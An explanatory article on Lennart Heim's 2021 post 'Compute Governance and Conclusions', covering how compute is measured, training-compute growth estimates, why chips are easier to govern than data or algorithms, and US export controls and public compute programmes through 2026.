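# Lennart Heim's "Compute Governance and Conclusions" (2021): the argument, the levers and the open questions

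## The 2021 sequence and what it means by compute

"Compute Governance and Conclusions" is a short blog post that Lennart Heim, a researcher with a background in hardware engineering, published on the forum LessWrong on 14 October 2021. Heim argues that computing power, or "compute", is an unusually governable input to artificial intelligence because it takes up physical space, uses a lot of energy and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Compute governance, as the approach is now called, means using control over computing hardware, or knowledge of who has it and what they do with it, to influence how people develop and use AI.

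"Compute Governance and Conclusions" is the third of four parts in Heim's sequence *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021). "Transformative AI" is a term from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to *Compute*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, part 1 ("What is Compute?") appeared on 23 September 2021, part 2 ("Forecasting Compute") on 2 October, and part 4, an appendix of research questions and notes on metrics, on 28 November. The index lists the governance post as a five-minute read and the first two parts as nineteen minutes each. The post is so short because it relies on those parts for its vocabulary and for the evidence that compute matters.

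Heim wrote the sequence during a summer fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. His mentors were Ashwin Acharya of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and Michael Andregg of the hardware company Fathom Radiant. He spent roughly 300 hours on it and labeled it "Exploratory to My Best Guess". He also called it a research trial to test whether the topic suited him, and did not claim that his lists were complete. When an early reader complained that part 1 contained little new, Heim agreed that it was more of a recap and said its newest element was probably an updated estimate of the growth in training compute.

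Heim trained in electrical and computer engineering and had researched how to run machine-learning systems on devices with very limited resources. He wrote that he was more confident about hardware than about what hardware trends meant for AI progress, which is a reason to give the hardware parts of the sequence more weight. He later co-founded Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research institute that tracks trends in AI, became a senior research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and then led the compute team at RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology. He now works as an independent researcher on semiconductors and AI policy in Washington, DC, and remains an adjunct fellow at GovAI.

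### Operations, computers and training runs

In part 1 of *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim defines compute as the manipulation of information, or any kind of calculation. An operation is a single step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or checking whether one is larger than the other. The compute a task uses is the number of operations the computer performs to complete it. For AI, the usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a calculation on numbers stored in a format that can represent both very large and very small values.

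"Compute" can also mean the speed at which a machine works, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Heim compares the amount of compute to the distance between two towns, which does not determine how long the journey takes because that also depends on the vehicle. Multiplying speed by time gives the amount. The petaflop/s-day, a common unit in the AI literature, is the work done by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. In his 2021 posts, Heim often writes "FLOPs" for both amount and speed, so the reader has to infer from context which he means.

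A computer in Heim's model has three elements: logic, which carries out operations; memory, which holds data; and the interconnect, which moves data between them. Any of these can limit the other two. In modern machines the logic can usually process more information per second than the interconnect delivers, so it sits idle some of the time, and faster logic alone would not help. The share of a chip's advertised speed that a real workload achieves is its utilisation. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report on AI timelines Heim uses in part 2, assumed a utilisation of about one third. On that assumption, a machine with an advertised speed of one petaflop/s performs about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ useful operations in a day, rather than 8.6 × 10¹⁹. Estimates of what a developer has trained, based on the chips it owns, need the same adjustment.

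AI systems use compute for training and inference. Training repeatedly adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, in response to data. Inference runs the trained network to get outputs, as when a voice assistant answers a question. Training needs far more compute than a single inference. Heim attributes this to the network typically having to pass over each training example thousands of times, and to the hardware also having to hold the training data. The first reason fits recent large language models poorly, since they see most of their text only once or a few times; their training runs are large because the models and the bodies of text are so large. But Heim's conclusion still holds, and he infers from it that someone who steals or otherwise acquires a trained model can run it with a small fraction of the compute used to train it,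 so controlling training hardware does little once the model has leaked.

Heim's "compute used" refers only to the final training run, which he treats as a proxy for what a system can do. He acknowledges that the total compute can differ a good deal from this figure, because developers first run many trials to adjust the network's design and settings. The figure also excludes later inference, which takes little compute per query but which users can repeat without limit.

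Heim counts operations because he considers compute at least as important as data and algorithms in explaining the AI progress of the 2010s. He relies on two sources for this view. One is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human insight. The other is the scaling hypothesis as described by the writer Gwern Branwen, which holds that making a suitable architecture larger is enough to produce new capabilities. Neither measures how much each input contributed. Heim concedes that the relative importance of the three was unclear, but says both ideas became more plausible to him as he worked.

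### How fast training compute has grown

The best-known estimate at the time came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing by a factor of about 11.5 a year. They estimated that it increased more than 300,000-fold between the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's Law, would have produced about a sevenfold increase.

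Heim and four colleagues collected compute estimates for 57 systems, including later ones such as GPT-3. For the 45 that dated from 2012 to mid-2021, Heim reported that compute doubled every 6.2 months, or grew about 3.8-fold a year. Over five years, that rate multiplies compute by about 820, while the earlier estimate of a doubling every 3.4 months multiplies it by about 200,000.

Part of the difference must come from which systems each group counted. OpenAI looked at the largest runs, while Heim's group included systems that were important publications, had many citations or set a record on a common benchmark. Heim warned that this selection probably affected the result. Many of the entries were also best guesses, because most developers did not disclose their compute, and a single guess can change the result substantially. Epoch AI now lists AlexNet at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and AlphaGo Zero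 at 6.5 × 10²⁰, an increase of about 1,400 times rather than 300,000. These figures imply that compute doubled roughly every 5.8 months between the two systems. This calculation uses only two end points, whereas OpenAI fitted its trend to a larger set of systems, but it suggests that the slower rate was closer to the truth even for the period OpenAI studied.

Heim declined to treat his number as a forecast, but later estimates have stayed close to it. A follow-up from March 2022, *Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute*, gave a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. For frontier language models, the most relevant group for policy today, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, as of its update of 5 November 2026. The table compares the estimates and converts between doubling times and yearly growth rates where a source gives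 only one.

| Source | Systems and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Largest training runs, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Heim | 45 notable systems, 2012 to mid-2021 | 6.2 months | 3.8× |
| *Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute* | 2012 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Epoch AI | Notable models since 2010 | 5.6 months | 4.4× |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

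The last row is the one to use today, because the figures from OpenAI and from Heim's sequence are out of date. Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year. These later estimates are not a fully independent check on Heim, who helped to found Epoch. His co-authors on the 2021 dataset also included Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos, who were both later at Epoch. But the later estimates rest on far more data, as Epoch's database of AI models has grown to more than 3,200 systems.

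### Effective compute

A count of operations misses something, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer of them. Heim deals with this in part 2 of *Transformative AI and Compute*, where he takes apart Cotra's timelines model. Cotra wanted the probability that by a given year someone could afford to train a transformative model. She needed an estimate of how much compute such a model would take, which she derived from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and an estimate of how much would be available. The sequence is mainly about availability, which is a product of three factors:

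**Effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic progress**

Spending is what a company or government will pay for the final training run. The number of operations per dollar depends on the price, speed and utilisation of hardware. Algorithmic progress is a multiplier for how much more a developer can achieve with one operation in a given year than in 2020. Multiplying the three therefore gives an amount of compute in 2020 terms.

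A hypothetical example shows how the factors compound over five years. Suppose spending on the largest run rises 10 times and, as Cotra assumed, the price of an operation halves every 2.5 years. Each dollar then buys 4 times as many operations after five years, so the largest run uses 40 times as many. For algorithms, Heim cites work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every 16 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 13.5 in five years (2^3.75), so effective compute grows about 540 times (40 × 13.5).

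The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra herself assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, which would lower the total to between 130 and 230 times. ImageNet is also only one image-recognition task. Heim left forecasts of algorithmic progress outside the scope of his work and noted that there was little public research on it.

Operations per dollar can rise because chips get better or because they get cheaper. Heim expected falling prices to take over if chip improvements slowed down, since manufacturers could then spread their design costs over longer production runs. Cotra's sketch of the next twenty years also separates the two. It multiplies a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors, 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and three separate factors of 2 from cheaper production and sale, for a total of 144. Heim also cautioned against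 using Moore's Law as the baseline for hardware progress and attributing all growth beyond it to bigger budgets. Moore's Law describes the number of transistors on a chip, so it does not capture the move in the early 2010s from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, which perform many calculations in parallel and suit neural networks far better.

Heim judged that spending could not keep growing at the rate it was then, though it still had a lot of room to grow. By the estimate he used, the most expensive training run in a published paper had cost about $1 million, while Cotra allowed for a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Ryan Carey, writing for the research group AI Impacts in 2018, had extrapolated OpenAI's trend and expected budgets to reach a ceiling of that size within 3.5 to 10 years.

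Training costs have kept rising, by a factor of 3.5 a year according to Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate they would grow more than 500-fold in five years, compared with 10-fold in the example above. Epoch also estimates that performance per dollar has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, which is faster than Cotra assumed. Multiplying the two rates gives about 5.2, close to Epoch's estimate that training compute grows 5 times a year, though the periods don't quite match. Most of the growth in compute has therefore come from higher spending, and a smaller part from better chips.

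Hardware enters only two of the formula's three terms, so a government that restricts chips can limit how many operations a developer buys, but not how much the developer gets out of each one. If the ImageNet rate held in general, a developer with a fixed amount of physical compute could, after five years, do work that would have taken about 13.5 times as much compute at the start.

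## Why compute looked easier to govern than data, talent or ideas

In part 3 of *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim argues that compute seems easier to govern than talent, ideas or data because it takes up physical space, needs energy and has a concentrated supply chain.

Most of this had appeared four months earlier in *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021), a list of topics for future research collected from people at GovAI. In its section on compute, Markus Anderljung wrote that compute was easier to detect than other inputs, because it requires energy and physical space, and that its supply chain was very concentrated. Heim credited the list, split its point about detection into two features, and added compute's need for water and the dominance of cloud companies. He did not repeat its warning that compute governance would probably not be enough if small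 amounts of compute could do a lot of harm, if developers could spread their compute too widely for anyone to trace, or if most of the harm came from governments with their own supply of compute.

### Space, energy and the supply chain

Heim wrote that supercomputer centres the size of a football field were the norm, which makes hardware easier to track than software. A government can look for such buildings on satellite images or in permit applications. But Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial sites, and that most also run work unrelated to AI. To learn which models a site hosts, a regulator would need its owner to monitor how customers use the computers, which raises privacy concerns.

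Heim treats cloud computing as part of the same feature. Companies such as Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud owned much of the hardware, and some of the best, such as Google's TPU chips, could only be rented at the time. Cloud companies are useful to a government mainly because they can deny access. A provider can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a chip that has left the country is much harder to control, as Heim said in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2023) published as *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. But providers generally know only how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Anderljung and Carlier had also noted that the heaviest users often own their hardware, and that a customer who loses one provider can find another. The social network Parler was offline for only about a month after Amazon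 dropped it in early 2021.

Energy use helps a government to count hardware as well as find it. Sastry and colleagues describe an Amazon cluster with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A system of eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 systems need about 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. By the same calculation, a site with a 100-megawatt connection can power at most about 78,000 such chips. The size of the connection does not show whether the chips are idle or being used for something other than AI. A government could refuse the connection, but that would stop every use of the site, including harmless ones. Heim gives water no separate role. Data centres use it for cooling, so water use is mostly another sign that a facility is large.

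For the supply chain, Heim relies on Saif Khan of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) described where the United States and its allies had the most leverage. In a companion policy brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), Khan says that making advanced chips takes more than 1,000 steps in many countries, but that some are "chokepoints" with very few suppliers. The best known is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light to print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. Sastry and colleagues report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and that Nvidia has over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

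Because advanced chips have so few suppliers, a handful of governments can count them as they are sold and deny them to particular buyers. These governments cannot recall chips they have already allowed to be sold, and buyers they refuse can still get computing power at a higher price. Khan estimated that a country limited to chips older than the 16-nanometre generation would pay about five times as much for computing as one with 5-nanometre chips, then the state of the art. Khan wanted to keep China dependent on imported chips. Heim adopted Khan's analysis of the chokepoints for the broader purpose of AI safety.

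In the 2023 interview, Heim called the concentrated supply chain a "state of affairs" rather than one of the "fundamental features" of hardware, because it could change, though he didn't expect it to soon. Khan thought that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines and might never succeed. CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* bases a similar forecast about lithography in general on a shortage of skilled workers, the complexity of the technology and the advantages of the existing monopolists. More recently, in CEPA's *From Washington to Veldhoven*, a summary of a policy discussion, several participants put China's lag in chip-making equipment closer to two years than ten. Their estimate is an impression and covers more than EUV machines, where ASML still had no competitor, but it is a reason not to treat the supply chain's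 concentration as permanent.

Heim adds in his conclusions that compute is easier to quantify than data or algorithms. Two text collections can be the same size but differ greatly in quality, and researchers have no agreed way to measure the difference. By contrast, if a developer runs 10,000 chips, each with an advertised speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for 90 days at the one-third utilisation that Cotra assumed, the chips will perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator who knows the number of chips can therefore rule out a much larger training run in that time, but cannot tell whether the developer trained one large model or ten smaller ones.

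### Why Heim asks who has compute

Part 1 of *Transformative AI and Compute* explains why Heim is interested in access to compute. His best guess was that nobody could use compute itself to make an AI system safe, because it varies only in quantity. Data and algorithms can also differ in kind. A developer can choose less biased data or design an algorithm to understand what people intend, but a computing operation is the same whether a careful or a careless developer performs it. More compute tends to produce a more capable system, which may also be more dangerous. A government can influence who gets compute, however, so Heim proposes regulating access to it.

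Heim called this premise "strongly simplified", and his own model of a computer shows why. Two clusters with the same number of operations per second can differ in memory and interconnect, and so in what they can train. A developer can also use extra operations to test a model for safety rather than to make it larger, so more compute is not always worse. But this makes access more important, because the effect of compute depends even more on who has it and how they use it.

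### From three features to four properties

Girish Sastry, Heim and 17 co-authors published a much fuller version of the argument in February 2024. The co-authors included Anderljung, as well as Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, whose unpublished work the GovAI list had cited. Sastry and colleagues say compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. They use these four properties to explain how governments could monitor AI development, steer resources and enforce rules.

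Detectability combines Heim's points about space and energy, and quantifiability moves from his conclusions into the main argument. Excludability is new as a separate property. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and while one person is using its full capacity, nobody else can. Anyone with a copy of an algorithm or published dataset, by contrast, can make another at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Excludability also explains why cloud companies matter better than physical space did, since their power over customers comes from being able to refuse service.

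Heim named talent, ideas and data as harder to govern than compute. Sastry and colleagues later rated all four inputs, along with trained models, on four properties. They rated only compute as high for excludability. The table gives their ratings for the other three properties.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
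| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, and compute's "high" rating applies only to large quantities of advanced AI chips. The last column fits the argument least well, because the trained model is what can do harm, and it is hard to detect.

### Falling costs and copied models

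The case for governing compute also assumes that dangerous systems need a lot of it, but the amount needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. In the 2023 interview, Rob Wiblin asked Heim when someone could train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4, which had cost about $100 million, for $100,000. Heim combined the trends in hardware prices and algorithms and estimated seven to eight years. He expected it to take longer in practice, partly because leading companies had stopped publishing their methods and partly because the memory on chips was improving more slowly than their speed. Wiblin replied that such obstacles add only a year or two when costs are falling exponentially, so restrictions on compute might work for only five to ten years. Heim defended the restrictions as a way to gain time to prepare, and did not claim that they would work forever.

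His other reply was that falling costs also help the leaders. He developed this argument with Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown in a 2023 paper on compute efficiency and the spread of AI capabilities, and described it to Wiblin and Harris as the combination of an "access effect" and a "performance effect". Suppose a leading company has 100 times as much compute as a small developer, and both become ten times more efficient. The small developer can now train a model that was out of its reach, which is the access effect. The company also gets ten times as much out of its compute, which is the performance effect, so its effective compute is still 100 times the small developer's.

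Whether that lead makes anyone safer depends on the balance between attack and defence, which Heim considered an open research question. If the best systems can protect people against weaker ones, governments can concentrate on the few leading companies. But if a model with a certain level of ability can help someone design a dangerous pathogen, a better model elsewhere may not prevent the attack. In that case, the access effect matters more, and compute governance only delays the problem.

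Copying can shorten the delay. Heim had already raised the theft of trained models in part 1. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy may take only a few dozen chips, and once a developer has published a model's weights, many people can run it on their own. Someone without the weights can reproduce some of a larger model's abilities by training a smaller model on its outputs. Serving thousands of users takes thousands of chips, so large deployments remain easier to find, but Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance works less well against small ones.

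They argue that because no regulator can find every copy of a model, governments also have to regulate its development. This is reasonable for models that could do severe harm as soon as they leak, and the authors want compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance. Regulating development does not help with models already in circulation.

### Ordinary chips and scattered sites

Developers might also stop needing the particular chips and buildings that a regulator can find. In *Compute Governance*, a post on the role of commodity hardware, Jan Kirchner (2022) considered whether ordinary processors (CPUs) could replace specialised AI chips. He took the idea from a program, SLIDE. Each input to a neural network activates only some of its units, so many of the calculations in a normal training run don't affect the output. SLIDE uses locality-sensitive hashing, a search technique,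 to pick out the units likely to activate, and skips the rest. Its developers reported training a network 3.5 times faster on a 44-core CPU than on an Nvidia V100, an AI chip, and later up to 7 times faster. If this worked for AI in general, controls on AI chips would miss many existing supercomputers and a large second-hand market.

Kirchner thought it probably wouldn't. The method needs networks in which few units activate at once, which rules out some designs, and it was unclear whether it would work for very large models. Few researchers had adopted it, whereas the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had spread through most of the field within three years. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that making up for the lack of specialised chips could take 100 times as many general ones. He also responded to the objection that chips are too common to regulate, saying that probably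 less than 1% of them matter for advanced AI.

The threat from training across many sites has grown since then. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes distributed training from decentralised training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. This need not be much of a problem for a regulator if each data centre is large and the developer is well known. In decentralised training, a community of contributors supplies the hardware and no central body coordinates the work, so there may be no large site to find.

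According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the weights of the network) across continents in this way. These models are far smaller than frontier models, but the paper warns that frontier training could become harder to detect within a decade if the methods keep improving. A developer could also divide a training run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. The paper cites a broader objection from a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. But as long as frontier training needs specialised chips, rather than just any computer, governments would have far less hardware to control.

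*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes, less drastically, that governments should write their rules to catch developers who scatter hardware on purpose. This seems right, because a developer who scatters the chips still has to buy or rent just as many for a training run. Scattering makes satellite images and power connections less useful, but it makes records of chip sales and cloud rentals more useful. Those records depend on the supply chain and the cloud companies.

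### The shift to inference

Heim's 2021 sequence focused on training, but inference already used a large amount of compute in total. Sastry and colleagues cite Google's estimate that inference accounted for 60% of the energy the company used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about 1:4 between training and inference compute, and predicts that inference's share will grow further. Developers now also use inference to improve performance, by letting a model reason for longer or generating many answers and choosing the best.

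This is a problem for laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which 10,000 of the chips described above would perform in about 35 days. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing thresholds attaches any duty to inference. As an illustration, it suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. The second model would fall well below the EU threshold.

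How often this can happen depends on how far additional inference can improve performance. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many techniques plateau, but that the performance of OpenAI's o3 model was still rising when the company demonstrated it with 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model used. Counting inference towards the threshold would be difficult, partly because a developer cannot know during training how much compute users will later spend on a task. *Beyond Training* recommends keeping the training thresholds as a first filter and adding other rules for what happens after training.

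Control over the hardware itself is weakened less, because inference at this scale also needs AI chips. Someone who steals a model that performs well only with a lot of inference must also find the chips to run it, so theft is a smaller worry for such models than Heim's argument in part 1 implies. But inference is easier to spread out than training. Chips working on separate answers hardly need to exchange data, so a developer can put them in many small sites, which a regulator looking for large clusters is likely to miss.

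## The levers: restricting access, paying for public research and monitoring use

Heim's October 2021 post proposes only two ways to act on compute: restricting access for developers who take too little care, and spending more public research money on hardware. He mentions monitoring once, saying the concentrated supply chain could make it possible. He refers readers to Anderljung and Carlier's list and his own appendix for further ideas.

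### Restricting access

In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim writes that people in AI governance seemed to agree more about compute than about other parts of their field. They wanted to restrict access to it for "less cautious actors", though they had not settled on concrete policies. He based this on his initial research and on conversations, which is thin evidence because he does not report whom he asked or how many of them agreed. He also does not define "less cautious", so one person could have meant the Chinese army and another an American company that was rushing.

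Anderljung and Carlier's list, which Heim cites, contains a disagreement about how tightly to restrict access to chips. CSET's researchers wanted the United States to consider controls on chips for the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and companies working with the Chinese military. Anderljung thought governments should use the chip bottleneck "sparingly, at least initially". He expected most of its value to come from keeping countries dependent on each other and from seeing where the chips went. He guessed that American policymakers would find it very hard not to overuse the bottleneck, and that overuse would push China to invest heavily in its own chip industry. He acknowledged that he might be too pessimistic, because the United States had let some supercomputers go to the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

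In a footnote, Heim called it "reasonable and somewhat likely" that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more strictly, and that they might legally classify it as weapons in the coming decades.

Harsher restrictions came within a year. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, imposed a licence requirement on advanced AI chips for all of China. BIS tightened the controls a year later, saying it wanted to keep China from using such technology to modernise its military (BIS, 2023). According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the 2023 rule adjusted the performance limits and added a worldwide licence requirement for companies with headquarters in restricted countries. These controls went well beyond the particular buyers that CSET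 had suggested. Heim told Wiblin and Harris in 2023 that the controls concerned data-centre chips for training AI, and that the chips in tanks and rockets were closer to those in a washing machine.

The policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out licence requirements for most of the world and added a control on the weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply, and BIS told its officers on 13 May 2025 not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to the subsidiaries they own, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended that extension for a year from 10 November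 2025. On 8 December, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee, JD Supra reports.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case if the chip is no more powerful than roughly the H200 and the exporter meets certain conditions. The sale must not delay orders from American customers, an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers. A company's exports of a product to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. This cap rises with American sales, so it limits China's share of the chips more than the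 number China can buy.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that wanted the chips outside China. Under the rules as written, such a company had a better chance of a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that they still needed licences for companies with Chinese parents, wherever those companies were (BIS, 2026). But a Chinese company could rent computing power from a foreign data centre without owning any chips. Anderljung had pointed out this gap in 2021, when American controls covered certain advanced chips but not cloud services that ran on them.

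A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. If each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and runs at one-third utilisation, they would take about 15 months to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The rule therefore applies to customers well short of the frontier.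 Data centres that work as a unit count together, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting a cluster.

The same rule requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule gives him wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards (Wang 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*). It also formally removes most of the January 2025 framework. Despite the reversals, Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards broader controls since October 2022, and Heim's forecast has held up well on that point.

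The United States has not classed AI chips as weapons. The January 2026 rule still treats them as items on the Commerce Control List, which covers civilian goods with possible military uses, and the November rule's arms-embargo list classifies buyers rather than chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act comes closest. The bill would give Congress oversight of chip sales to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales", its sponsor said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025). The committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to Lawfare, and the Senate's annual defence bill included it by July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Heim allowed decades for this part of his forecast, so it remains open.

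It is harder to tell whether the controls work. A fact sheet described in Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) cites China's admission that it cannot beat the United States in AI without better chips. Those who favour sales reply that the permitted chips are not the most advanced and that selling them keeps Beijing dependent on American technology. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler said in a BIS release (2026) that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

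The case for selling assumes that China will buy. But Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. If Sacks was right, this looks much like the outcome that Anderljung feared, and looser rules may not bring the old dependence back. Other evidence points to continuing demand. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Neither report measures how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI, which would require knowing what Chinese developers would have trained with unrestricted access.

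The controls also make cooperation harder. Anderljung had worried that export controls would tie compute governance too closely to national security and make global agreements harder to reach. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened to respond to the November rule. The rules also sort buyers mainly by where they or their parent companies are headquartered, which is a poor measure of how cautious they are. Even a careful Chinese laboratory needs a licence, but the rules don't limit how many chips a reckless American one can buy at home.

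### Paying for public research

University computer science groups used to spend little on equipment. Heim predicted that, within the decade, publicly funded AI groups would spend much more of their money on compute, as high-energy physics and biology groups already do on infrastructure. He thought they should, because otherwise they could not compete. He also saw a "compute divide" already. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, which he cited, found that large technology companies and elite universities had increased their presence at major AI conferences since 2012, while that of other universities had declined.

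A commenter on *Transformative AI and Compute* asked how certain Heim was, arguing that governments might well pay for AI because they already fund physics and biology. Heim stood by both the prediction and the warning, but said he would change his mind if algorithmic innovation proved to be a stronger driver of progress than he thought. He also pointed to signs that governments were willing to pay, such as Compute Canada and the National AI Research Cloud that the US government was considering. The commenter then realised they had misread the passage and agreed with him.

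Anderljung and Carlier's list raises the harder question of why a government should give researchers compute rather than money. Buying in bulk is cheaper, and universities may underestimate how much compute matters or make it administratively difficult to buy. But companies run expensive experiments partly to improve products and attract talent. Academics need citations, and hiring another postdoc may produce more of them than a large training run would. If so, some academics spend little on compute because it suits them, and a public computing fund would not by itself make them competitive with companies.

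The research cloud became the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). In January 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, and a year later the National Science Foundation started a pilot with computing time from federal agencies and donations from companies. The proposal was modest compared with commercial budgets. If training costs rose from GPT-4's $100 million at Epoch AI's rate of 3.5-fold a year, a single frontier run three years later would cost about $4.3 billion, more than the task force's entire proposed budget. NAIRR can still be worthwhile, since academics can study existing models or test ideas at a small scale without training frontier models. California also plans a public cluster, called CalCompute, but the law that created it made the work depend on later funding.

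Meanwhile the divide has widened. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Heim analyzed data on 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies' share of total computing performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Their dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but gaps in the data can't easily explain a doubling in six years. Heim correctly warned that public groups would fall behind at the frontier. His prediction about their budgets is harder to judge, because these figures measure who owns the hardware, not how a university group divides its grants.

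### Monitoring use

Most of the early ideas about monitoring come from Anderljung and Carlier's list rather than from Heim's post. Anderljung suggested that compute providers could adopt "know your customer" checks, like those banks use against money laundering, and find out how much compute each customer has. He also described an unpublished proposal by Shahar Avin under which people would have more duties the more compute they had access to. Anyone with access to a large amount would have to report what they used it for, false reports would be illegal, and a regulator could make spot checks.

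Anderljung wanted to begin with small, clear cases that would set a precedent. He warned that heavier duties could turn providers against later rules, slow AI development and intrude on customers' privacy. Customers might also leave for providers with looser rules, including ones abroad. He expected such moves to have large effects and saw this as a reason to coordinate the rules internationally.

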